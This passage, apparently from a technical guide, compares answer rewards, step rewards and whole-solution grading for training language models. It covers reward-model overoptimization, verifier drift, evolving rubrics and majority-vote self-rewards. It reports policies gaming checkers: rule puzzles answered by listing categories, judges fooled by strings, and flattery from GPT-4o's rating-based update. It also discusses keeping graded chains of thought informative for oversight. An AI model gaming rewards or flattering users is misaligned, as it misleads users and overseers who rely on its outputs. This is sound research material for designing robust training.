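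Restoring the environment, including its files, databases and accounts, solves part of the problem but takes a lot of time and computation. In one set-up for software engineering tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Running nine continuations from each turn would add 576 partial runs to each original run, and each would need a reset that can take from seconds to minutes. Giving every step equal credit also works worst in these tasks, because choosing the right tool gets the same advantage as dozens of routine actions. Researchers who trained agents with equal credit saw them start repeating the same safe actions.

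Several methods, including HCAPO and C3, have a language model read the finished run and predict how it would have gone if one turn had been different. This avoids new runs, but the credit then depends on the model's prediction of how the environment would have responded. A run's success doesn't show whether a particular turn caused it or merely preceded it. GiGPO instead compares actions from different runs that reached the same recorded state, which works only if the record includes everything that affects the outcome.

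A designer can check such scores on a small scale. For the pens order, the designer would save a copy of the shop just before the agent redeems the code, restore it for every branch, and compare the measured effect with the model's estimate. If the two often differ on whether a step helped, the estimates aren't reliable enough to train on.

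## Choosing between answer rewards and step rewards

Scoring or crediting individual steps takes labels, extra sampling or another model, and each of these can add errors. A designer who already has a checker for final answers needs to know whether the extra work would produce more right answers or, as the first comparison suggested, only sounder reasoning.

### The early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version imitated the full human-written solutions in the dataset. Another started from a few worked examples and trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers picked one.

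| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two versions got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors. With majority voting, however, the ranges of the two reasoning-error estimates overlap. Supplying a final answer took one to four tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

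The paper's summary reports a more striking fall in trace error, from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this doesn't compare answer supervision with step supervision. The 14.0% comes from an earlier system, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The 3.4% comes from the team's best system, which imitated written solutions and then trained against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. In the study's most direct test of step rewards, a PRM did no better than that reward model. It gave a trace error of 3.8%, and 12.9% of answers were wrong instead of 12.7%.

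One reason may be that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result.

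A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a clear advantage for step supervision, but it tested only how well reward models picked the best of many solutions sampled from a fixed policy, without training the policy by reinforcement learning. Its large step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It also outperformed an outcome-trained model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

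Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that changed only the labels. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on either its labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, or checks of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The PRM's whole-solution labels also beat answer checks, because they didn't mark lucky solutions like C as correct.

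The two studies are consistent. Uesato's group had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while the later group had them for about 75,000. In the later group's smaller experiment, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches the 2022 result. The advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew.

The later problems were also harder, which makes the location of an error more informative. If a policy fails a problem 95% of the time, learning that it failed again provides only 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error provides another 3.3 bits.

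Only the 2022 study trained policies on step rewards. When training started from the model that imitated written solutions, the error rate under majority voting was 17.6% with the PRM and 20.2% with direct answer checks. The learned outcome reward gave 17.8%, so a designer could get most of the PRM's improvement over answer checks without step labels.

A PRM can be worth building even if the designer never trains a policy against it. Using it to choose among finished solutions is safer than training against it, because the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions had the lowest PRM scores, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

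### Why DeepSeek-R1 left step rewards out

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. DeepSeek-AI also held that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a process for retraining the reward model.

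How hard it is to define and judge steps depends on the task. An agent's actions are already separate, and a program can check a line of arithmetic. The claim that reward hacking is inevitable is too strong, though it did happen in most of the trial runs that used a PRM as the only reward. Occasional answer checks prevented it in some runs, and conditional reward modelling avoided it without an answer key. Retraining does add expense, because a PRM trained on one policy's mistakes may miss those of a later version.

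This account gives reasons but no measured comparison, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from step rewards. R1 does show that a strong base model with plenty of checkable problems can learn to reason well without them. DeepSeek-AI introduced learned preference rewards only in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) argues that this was feasible only because earlier stages had established the model's reasoning.

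### Step scores as a fallback

Answer rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from when every solution in a group is wrong, which is common on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, every solution in the group was wrong for 45.6% of problems from the MATH dataset, and still for 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

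The VeriGate method uses a PRM only on those groups. Each step then gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps, standardized across all the steps in the group.

On the pens problem, the checker accepts some solutions and rejects others, so VeriGate doesn't use the PRM and C keeps its undeserved reward. VeriGate would help if all four solutions were wrong, because the PRM could then score one like B, which goes wrong only at the discount, higher than one that gets the number of groups wrong.

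The researchers tested the gate and the step credit separately. These are averages across six mathematics benchmarks for the smaller policy, calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checker, ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, Dr. GRPO (a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per solution, on every problem | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per solution, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
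| Step credit from the PRM, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Step credit from the PRM, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Limiting when the PRM is used made more difference than dividing its scores among the steps. VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points but beat Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, by only 1.2. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%.

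Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%. These are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low scores. For the larger policy, about 70% of the reported improvement comes from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or from two to three of the exam's 30 problems.

The gate also turns the PRM on where its scores are least reliable. On the harder collection, the PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions. Because VeriGate adds up the later step scores, filler steps could also be rewarded in these groups, although the gate limits how often this happens. VeriGate is a sensible option for a designer who already has a PRM, but its gains are too small to justify building one for this purpose alone.

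The gains from PURE with occasional answer checks, and from conditional reward modelling, were also measured in policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer. These experiments show that step rewards can help, but they don't establish that the benefit would hold for a much larger policy or a much longer training run.

### When step rewards fail

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of step reward in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* and found none that worked. One dataset contains questions that resemble a long version of the pens problem. Each question describes relations between the prices of restaurant dishes and asks for one price, which takes 5 to 14 deductions to find. The researchers removed a necessary relation from half of these questions, so the right answer to that half is "Unknown". Questions in a second dataset ask whether a conclusion follows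 from a long chain of logical rules.

The team trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line break or explicit tag. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, then tried weighted mixtures. The step scores came from a language model acting as a judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from measures of the policy's uncertainty. The paper reports that none of these gave a useful training signal, but it includes no numerical results for them.

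The rules also failed, even though a rule that compares a price with its known value avoids many of the mistakes a PRM makes. Errors in a learned reward model therefore can't explain all the failures.

The results don't favour answer rewards either. With ordinary GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which earned them 50%. The next table shows how they did when the team added a correct worked solution to each group of samples, and when it trained them on easier questions first.

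| Training on the price questions | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Correct solution added to each group | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% |
| Easier questions first | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The models mostly lacked successful reasoning to learn from, and dividing the reward more finely didn't supply it. When a policy almost never succeeds, worked solutions or easier problems are therefore worth trying before training a process reward model (PRM). The study covers only small models and artificial tasks, so it isn't evidence against step rewards in general.

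### What the theory allows

Answer rewards seem, in theory, to require far more data than step rewards. Suppose that at each of 20 decisions, a good policy chooses a certain action twice as often as the policy that produced the data. The full sequence of those actions is then about a million (2²⁰) times rarer in the data than under the good policy. Learning from whole sequences would therefore seem to require a million times as much data, and learning from single steps only twice as much.

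Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes instead of steps increases the data needed by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, for example, 20 decisions would multiply the data by 400 instead of a million. Coverage means that the data include, often enough, the situations and actions a good policy would encounter.

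They also proved that if the designer has a verifier or can sample continuations, any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward. Answer labels can therefore be used to compute step rewards, as in VinePPO, which estimates values from continuations. They conclude that any gap between answer and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a basic shortage of information.

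The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for written reasoning. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so data from one game can help with another. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so two solutions never share a state once they diverge. Covering the last steps of a good solution therefore means covering nearly the whole solution. Step supervision needs this coverage too, so its comparison with answer rewards still holds, but both may be impractical if the policy never samples anything close to a good solution.

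A polynomial factor can also require much more data when a solution has thousands of steps. The theorem covers only the amount of data, not whether GRPO will use it well or how much computation that will take. It also doesn't help when the outcome reward leaves out something the designer wants. If the answer checker gives A and C the same reward, more samples won't teach the policy to prefer A.

### Grading the whole argument

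A third option is to have a model give the complete solution a single score. The designer doesn't have to divide the text into steps, and the grader can detect an omission such as C's missing discount. The policy still receives only one number per solution, so this doesn't solve credit assignment. Whole-solution scoring is most useful for proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

DeepSeek-AI used this approach for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that writes mathematical proofs. Its grader lists the faults in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek-AI trained the grader to match scores from human experts, but a grader can give the right score for a wrong reason. For example, it could give C a 0 but list the wrong fault, that 12 pens don't make four groups.

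DeepSeek-AI therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults the grader describes are real and justify the score. The grader's reward is how closely its score matches the experts' scores, multiplied by the result of this check, so a grader that invents a fault earns little even if its score is right. The trained grader then supplies the reward for the policy that writes the proofs. The second model can also make mistakes, so people still need to read a sample of the criticisms.

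Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, graded whole runs by agents that search the web, read files and execute code. Their reward model analyses a run, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 1. The reward for the policy adds this score to the result of the answer check:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}.$$

The policy was Qwen3-8B, trained on eight A800 GPUs. The baseline had the same initial fine-tuning but trained with the answer check alone. In a third version, the policy also read the critique during training and tried again. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the text questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on two tests of web search.

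| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Answer check and score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Answer check, score and critique | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

On GAIA, the score alone added 2.9 points, or three questions out of 103, and adding the critiques gained another seven questions. A critique can describe what the policy should change, which a lower score can't. The third version also generated a second attempt for each first attempt, so some of its improvement may come from the extra samples.

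The way the designer combines the scores can affect whether training encourages lucky answers. Suppose the checker accepts "six pounds" and a grader gives A and D 0.95, B 0.6 and C 0.2. Under the formula above, C earns 1.06 and a GRPO advantage of +0.24, so training still encourages it. Multiplying the answer check by the grader's score instead gives C a reward of 0.2 and an advantage of −0.75. When the scores are added and all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the answer check cancels out. GRPO's standardization then removes the factor of 0.3, and the grader alone determines the update.

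### Cheaper ways to judge steps

A designer who wants step scores may not need many step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* estimates that labelling wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model (PRM) had scored highly is about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. The estimate comes from an experiment with simulated annotators, and retraining the PRM along the way proved unstable.

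Programs can check some steps without labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checks derived from the declared input and output types of each operation. A calculator could similarly show that C's step 4 × 2 = 6 is wrong, but it would not detect that a correct calculation leaves out the discount. These checks are most useful when the work already consists of formal operations, such as program calls or database queries.

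Answer labels can also be used to train a judge to assess steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to reason about a solution and predict whether its outcome is correct, and rewards only the prediction. Assessing the steps accurately should improve the prediction, so training reinforces accurate assessment. This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome. Solution C would have the opposite effect, because its answer is correct and a judge that detected the false price and predicted failure would get no reward.

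In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a critique after each step. It earns a reward when its verdict on the final answer matches the checker's, and this reward affects only the critique tokens. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score across five mathematics benchmarks from 41.2% to 48.4%. That training also included an ordinary answer reward, so the gain doesn't show that the critiques improved the model's reasoning.

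### Keeping the reasoning informative

A grader has to read a reasoning step to score it, and training on those scores can make the visible reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers also read chains of thought to understand what a model is doing, so this risk is a general reason to keep graders from seeing them. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

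There is still a reasonable case for supervising the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that step supervision encourages reasoning that people can follow and rewards good reasoning directly, rather than using the outcome as a proxy. It also found no loss of accuracy that might discourage developers from adopting step supervision, although it tested this only in mathematics and only by ranking solutions.

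Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect the reward for that action. This argument applies most directly to actions that people can understand and evaluate. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, so approving every written step doesn't prove that the underlying process was sound.

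Developers sometimes reward the chain of thought for a modest goal, such as readability. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A readable chain of thought may still omit part of the model's reasoning.

A designer can often avoid the conflict by having the policy write a separate solution after its private chain of thought. A grader can then check the steps in that solution without reading the chain of thought. Training will still change the private reasoning, since it helps produce the solution, but the reward won't directly depend on how good that reasoning looks.

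### Making the choice

An answer reward is the best starting point when a reliable checker exists, because the evidence for adding step rewards mostly shows small gains on small models. There is more reason to judge the working when a right answer isn't enough. In a tutoring program that uses the pens problem, for example, the designer could check the final price, have a grader assess the explanation shown to the pupil, and multiply the two scores. C would then earn little, and no grader would need to read the private reasoning.

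| Question | Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a reliable checker? | Yes | Reward the checked result. If every sample fails, try easier problems or worked solutions, then step scores as a fallback. |
| | No | Grade the whole argument, and have people check the grader's criticisms as well as its scores. |
| How long is the task? | Short | Give each solution one reward. |
| | Long | Test finer credit if the designer can check intermediate results or restart from them. |
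| What do step labels cost? | Little, or a program can check the steps | Compare step rewards with an answer-only run that uses the same computation. |
| | A lot | Use answer labels, and save human labels for convincing wrong solutions. |
| Does valid reasoning matter in itself? | Yes | Require both a right result and sound working. |
| | No | Reward the result, and use any PRM to choose among finished solutions. |
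| Must the private reasoning stay informative? | Yes | Keep graders away from it, and grade actions or a separately written solution. |
| | No | Step rewards can cover all the reasoning, if they beat an answer-only run. |

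## Keeping the reward valid as the model changes

A designer tests a reward on the policy before training. Thousands of updates later, the policy writes different solutions, and the test results may no longer hold. This can happen in three ways: the scorer stays fixed while the policy starts to write kinds of responses that nobody tested the scorer on, the designer changes the reward partway through training, or the scorer itself trains alongside the policy. A graph of the average reward can look the same in all three cases, so it helps to identify the cause before trying to fix anything.

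### A fixed scorer and a moving policy

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and training then pushes the policy towards responses unlike them. As Pan and colleagues point out, the reward model then has to extrapolate from what it learned. Researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved by its *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the starting model. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model, the KL divergence for a problem $x$ is

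$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence compares how probable each response is under the current policy and under the starting model, averaged over the responses that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the starting model gave the correct full price in half of its solutions to the pens problem and £6 in the rest, and the current policy gives the correct price 95% of the time. If nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49.

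Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the intended reward changes as this distance grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. They found *overoptimization*, meaning that the large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

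With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the large model's score in the reinforcement learning runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | about 0 |

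The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, which is about 20, and falls to zero by about 55. Whatever the coefficients, it reaches zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Stopping early loses little, since half the peak distance already gives 85% of the maximum gain.

Gao and colleagues suggest two causes for the curve's shape. Training partly selects for responses whose scores are too high because of random error, which slows progress but doesn't reverse it under their assumptions. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves turned down later. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same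 distance, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A penalty on KL divergence is a common safeguard, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the "true" reward at any given KL distance from the starting model, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. They also warn that the relationship they found between distance and reward may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. Because the "true" reward was another model's score, the experiments also leave out any gap between what people label as better and what they want.

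Later work extended the curve in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

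$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

The square root of $K$ matches the early part of the older curve, but the limit set by the data is new. Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, which grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 11.5 and the achievable gain by only 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They applied the reward by choosing the best of many samples or by reweighting them, not by reinforcement learning. A designer using GRPO therefore can't take a KL limit from the formula, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement.

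These studies mostly used general instructions as prompts, but the two scores can also separate in reasoning tasks with a checker. Distance alone is a poor guide to when this happens. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues on puzzles in which the policy has to find a rule that sorts examples into categories. The checker tested only whether the proposed rule sorted the given examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the category of each example instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard puzzles. The checker's reward and the true reward began to separate at about step 250. By contrast, programs that wrongly passed the leaky Python tests became no more common over 800 steps. Separation depends mostly on whether the policy can reach an error that the checker rewards on many problems, which may happen early or never.

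### Verifiers that miss better-written mistakes

A verifier can also become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy isn't exploiting it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

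If the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model, Youden's index (J) would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. If half of the solutions are also correct, the average gap in GRPO advantage between correct and wrong solutions would fall from 1.19 to 0.20. Verifiers actually accepted nearly all correct solutions from the strongest models, but even at 100% acceptance, J would be only 0.17.

This is probably because weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, whereas strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. In the pens problem, a weak model might write that the full price is £6 and later take the discount off £8. A stronger one that misreads the offer as three pens for £3 would work out £12, take off a quarter and answer £9. Its steps would all be consistent, so a verifier would catch the mistake only by checking the solution against the question.

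On harder problems, verifiers make the opposite error and reject more correct solutions. The verifiers in this study, including Qwen2.5-72B, tended to do this when they tried to solve the problem themselves, failed, and compared answers. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi take from the study, the rejection rate for correct solutions rises from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49% on the hardest. A designer who moves an improving policy on to harder problems may therefore see the verifier both accept more wrong solutions and reject more correct ones. A bigger verifier may not help much, since GPT-4o added little more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier did on solutions by strong models.

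Zhou and colleagues compared different models, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 shows only what could happen to a single model during training. A verifier that has a correct reference answer is also much less exposed to this problem, since it doesn't have to judge the argument. Gupta and Joshi call it only a hypothesis that such verifiers become less reliable in the same way as the model changes. Rad and colleagues' theory allows for changing error rates, and the sign of J at each moment determines whether the policy is learning or unlearning. A policy can therefore learn at first and later unlearn under the same verifier.

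### When the designer changes the reward

Designers change rewards during a project for good reasons, such as correcting a fault or adding a goal they had overlooked. Each change alters which solutions training favours, sometimes in ways that aren't obvious from the change.

A length penalty is a simple example. Suppose solutions A and D to the pens problem take 300 tokens each, B takes 280, and C takes only 120 because it skips the discount. The checker accepts number words, and the designer subtracts 0.001 from the reward per token to discourage rambling.

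| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the penalty | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Advantage without the penalty | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Advantage with the penalty | +0.44 | −1.71 | +0.83 | +0.44 |

C's unsound solution now gets nearly twice the advantage of A's sound one, because leaving out a step saves tokens. A length correction doesn't prevent overoptimization either. In the experiments on direct preference methods, it changed the balance between KL divergence and quality, but it did not reduce the eventual decline and may have made it worse. Penalizing responses that hit the length limit also penalizes some that would have reached the right answer.

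Changing the weights can have larger effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

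For example, a pupil might be proud of a clumsy but correct solution to the pens problem. The main reward gives 0.7 to a reply with honest advice and 0.5 to one with empty praise, while the pupil's approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. In a weighted average of the two, the empty praise scores higher once approval has more than 29% of the weight. If the pupil's answer is wrong instead, the main reward might give 1 for correcting it and 0 for agreeing. With the same approval scores, agreeing scores higher only when approval has more than 67% of the weight. Flattery therefore appears first where the main reward barely distinguishes the replies, and a test that checks only for false statements would miss it.

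OpenAI's usual tests missed the flattery. Its offline evaluations and a small trial with users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its launch checks and released the update anyway. Because it had made several changes together, its account can't show how much the user ratings alone contributed. Adding one change at a time would have made that easier to find out.

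Repairs to tests and environments are usually worth making, and some are cheap. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. They also describe stricter graders for agents, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate. But a repair also breaks the comparison with earlier results. If stricter tests reject programs that used to pass, the average reward may fall by ten points even though the policy hasn't changed. The designer can separate the effect of a repair from changes in the policy by scoring the same saved responses before and after the repair.

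New preference data can restore a reward model that the policy has outgrown, provided the comparisons use the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a designer retrains the reward model at equal intervals. With $k$ reward models, each used over a distance of $d/k$, the final reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k).$$

With the earlier coefficients, training against a single reward model leaves no gain at a distance of 55. Using four reward models in succession over the same distance gives a gain of about 19, because the policy moves only about 14 from the point where each one was trained. This calculation assumes that the distances add up and that every new reward model has the same coefficients, but the team tested neither assumption over repeated rounds. Retraining also doesn't recover the effort lost to random errors in the labels.

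Retraining a judge on known failures has narrower effects. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42 across ten runs, and the collapses that these errors had caused no longer occurred. But a new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the next policy could exploit them.

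### Scorers that train alongside the policy

If a fixed scorer becomes out of date, an obvious remedy is to keep training it. *PRIME*, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, does this for step rewards without any step labels. It uses two language models that begin as copies of the same starting model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed and the other, $\pi_\phi$, trains. The reward for token $y_t$ is

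$$r(y_t) = c\,\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $c$ is a constant. At first the models are identical and every token earns zero. After each batch of solutions, a checker marks the final answers, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the token rewards of a right solution add up to a high total and those of a wrong one to a low total.

Suppose that after some training, $\pi_\phi$ gives the "8" in "the full price is £8" a probability of 0.9, where the fixed model gives it 0.6, and gives the "6" in "£6" a probability of 0.1, where the fixed model gives it 0.4. With $c = 1$, the correct "8" gets a reward of +0.41 and the wrong "6" gets −1.39. PRIME calculates the returns from these token rewards and from the final answer separately, then adds them.

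*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that an outcome reward written in this form also defines scores for the intermediate steps. PRIME extended this idea by continuing to update the scorer on the policy's own solutions. The updates need only an answer check for each solution, whereas estimating step rewards from continuations takes about ten times as many samples. On difficult mathematics problems, Cui and colleagues report 6.9% better performance than with outcome rewards alone, and the same performance from 2.5 times fewer samples. The larger gain in the paper's summary, 15.1%, is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes whatever the answer reward contributed. A fixed scorer lost accuracy as the policy changed, which supports updating it.

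Cui and colleagues also claim that updating the scorer fundamentally reduces reward hacking. Updating keeps the scorer matched to the policy, so it does reduce hacking that depends on an outdated scorer. But it doesn't fix errors in the answer check, which is the only thing that keeps the scorer matched to the designer's goal. Because C's answer is right, PRIME trains its scorer to give C's tokens a high total, even though they include the wrong price. Similarly, if the checker accepts any response containing a certain word, the updated scorer will learn to reward that word.

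Step scores from this method have another weakness. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), training directly fits only the total for a complete solution, but PRIME then uses the running totals of unfinished ones. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd to the original method brought no further improvement. Answer labels may already supply the information that step labels would add, or the Math-Shepherd labels may have been too noisy to help.

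#### Rubrics that change during training

A designer can anticipate only some of the tricks a policy will learn, so they can also have a language model revise the rubric during training. Suppose the tutoring program's rubric awards 3 points for "applies the discount", and the policy learns to write "after the 25% discount" without subtracting anything. The language model compares recent solutions, finds the phrase, and replaces the criterion with "subtracts a quarter of the full price". It can also drop criteria that every solution meets, since these no longer affect the advantages.

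Recent evidence indicates that policies exploit rubrics more as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues of the criteria that a judge began to credit during training. Under a weak medical judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such growth. But when other judges compared responses from before and after training without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's responses for 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric had left out things that mattered.

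That second result is the best reason to revise rubrics, because a better judge can't supply a missing criterion. But the reviser needs information beyond the policy's responses. If most solutions omit the discount, a reviser that treats the common pattern as normal may delete the criterion, and the policy will then no longer be penalized for the omission. A policy trained with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for one trained with rubrics based on references. It is safer to give the reviser reference answers and have a person approve any deletion or change of weight.

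#### Grading by majority vote

The scorer is most closely tied to the policy when the reward comes from the policy's own votes. The policy samples a group of answers, the most common one becomes the reference, and every solution that matches it earns a reward of 1. This needs no answer key. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model may have already seen some of the problems.

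Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can work even when that answer is usually wrong. At the start of training in that experiment, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that in ten solutions to a harder version of the pens problem, three give £4.50, one gives the right answer of £6, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The majority answer is £4.50, the most common one. The three solutions that give it wrongly get a reward and the right solution wrongly gets 0, but the other six correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

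Training then makes £4.50 more common. Once nine of the ten solutions give £4.50 and one gives £6, every reward is wrong, yet the average reward has risen from 0.3 to 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another run, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. He and colleagues studied several self-generated rewards on full training sets. All eventually collapsed, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings.

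A collapse may not show in average accuracy at first. In pooled results for three models, average accuracy had stayed level or improved, but the models had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. A little outside evidence prevents much of this. Checking majority answers with Lean proofs gave almost the same average accuracy across nine benchmarks as training with the true answers (35.40 and 35.56, respectively). Labeling a fifth of the problems also prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

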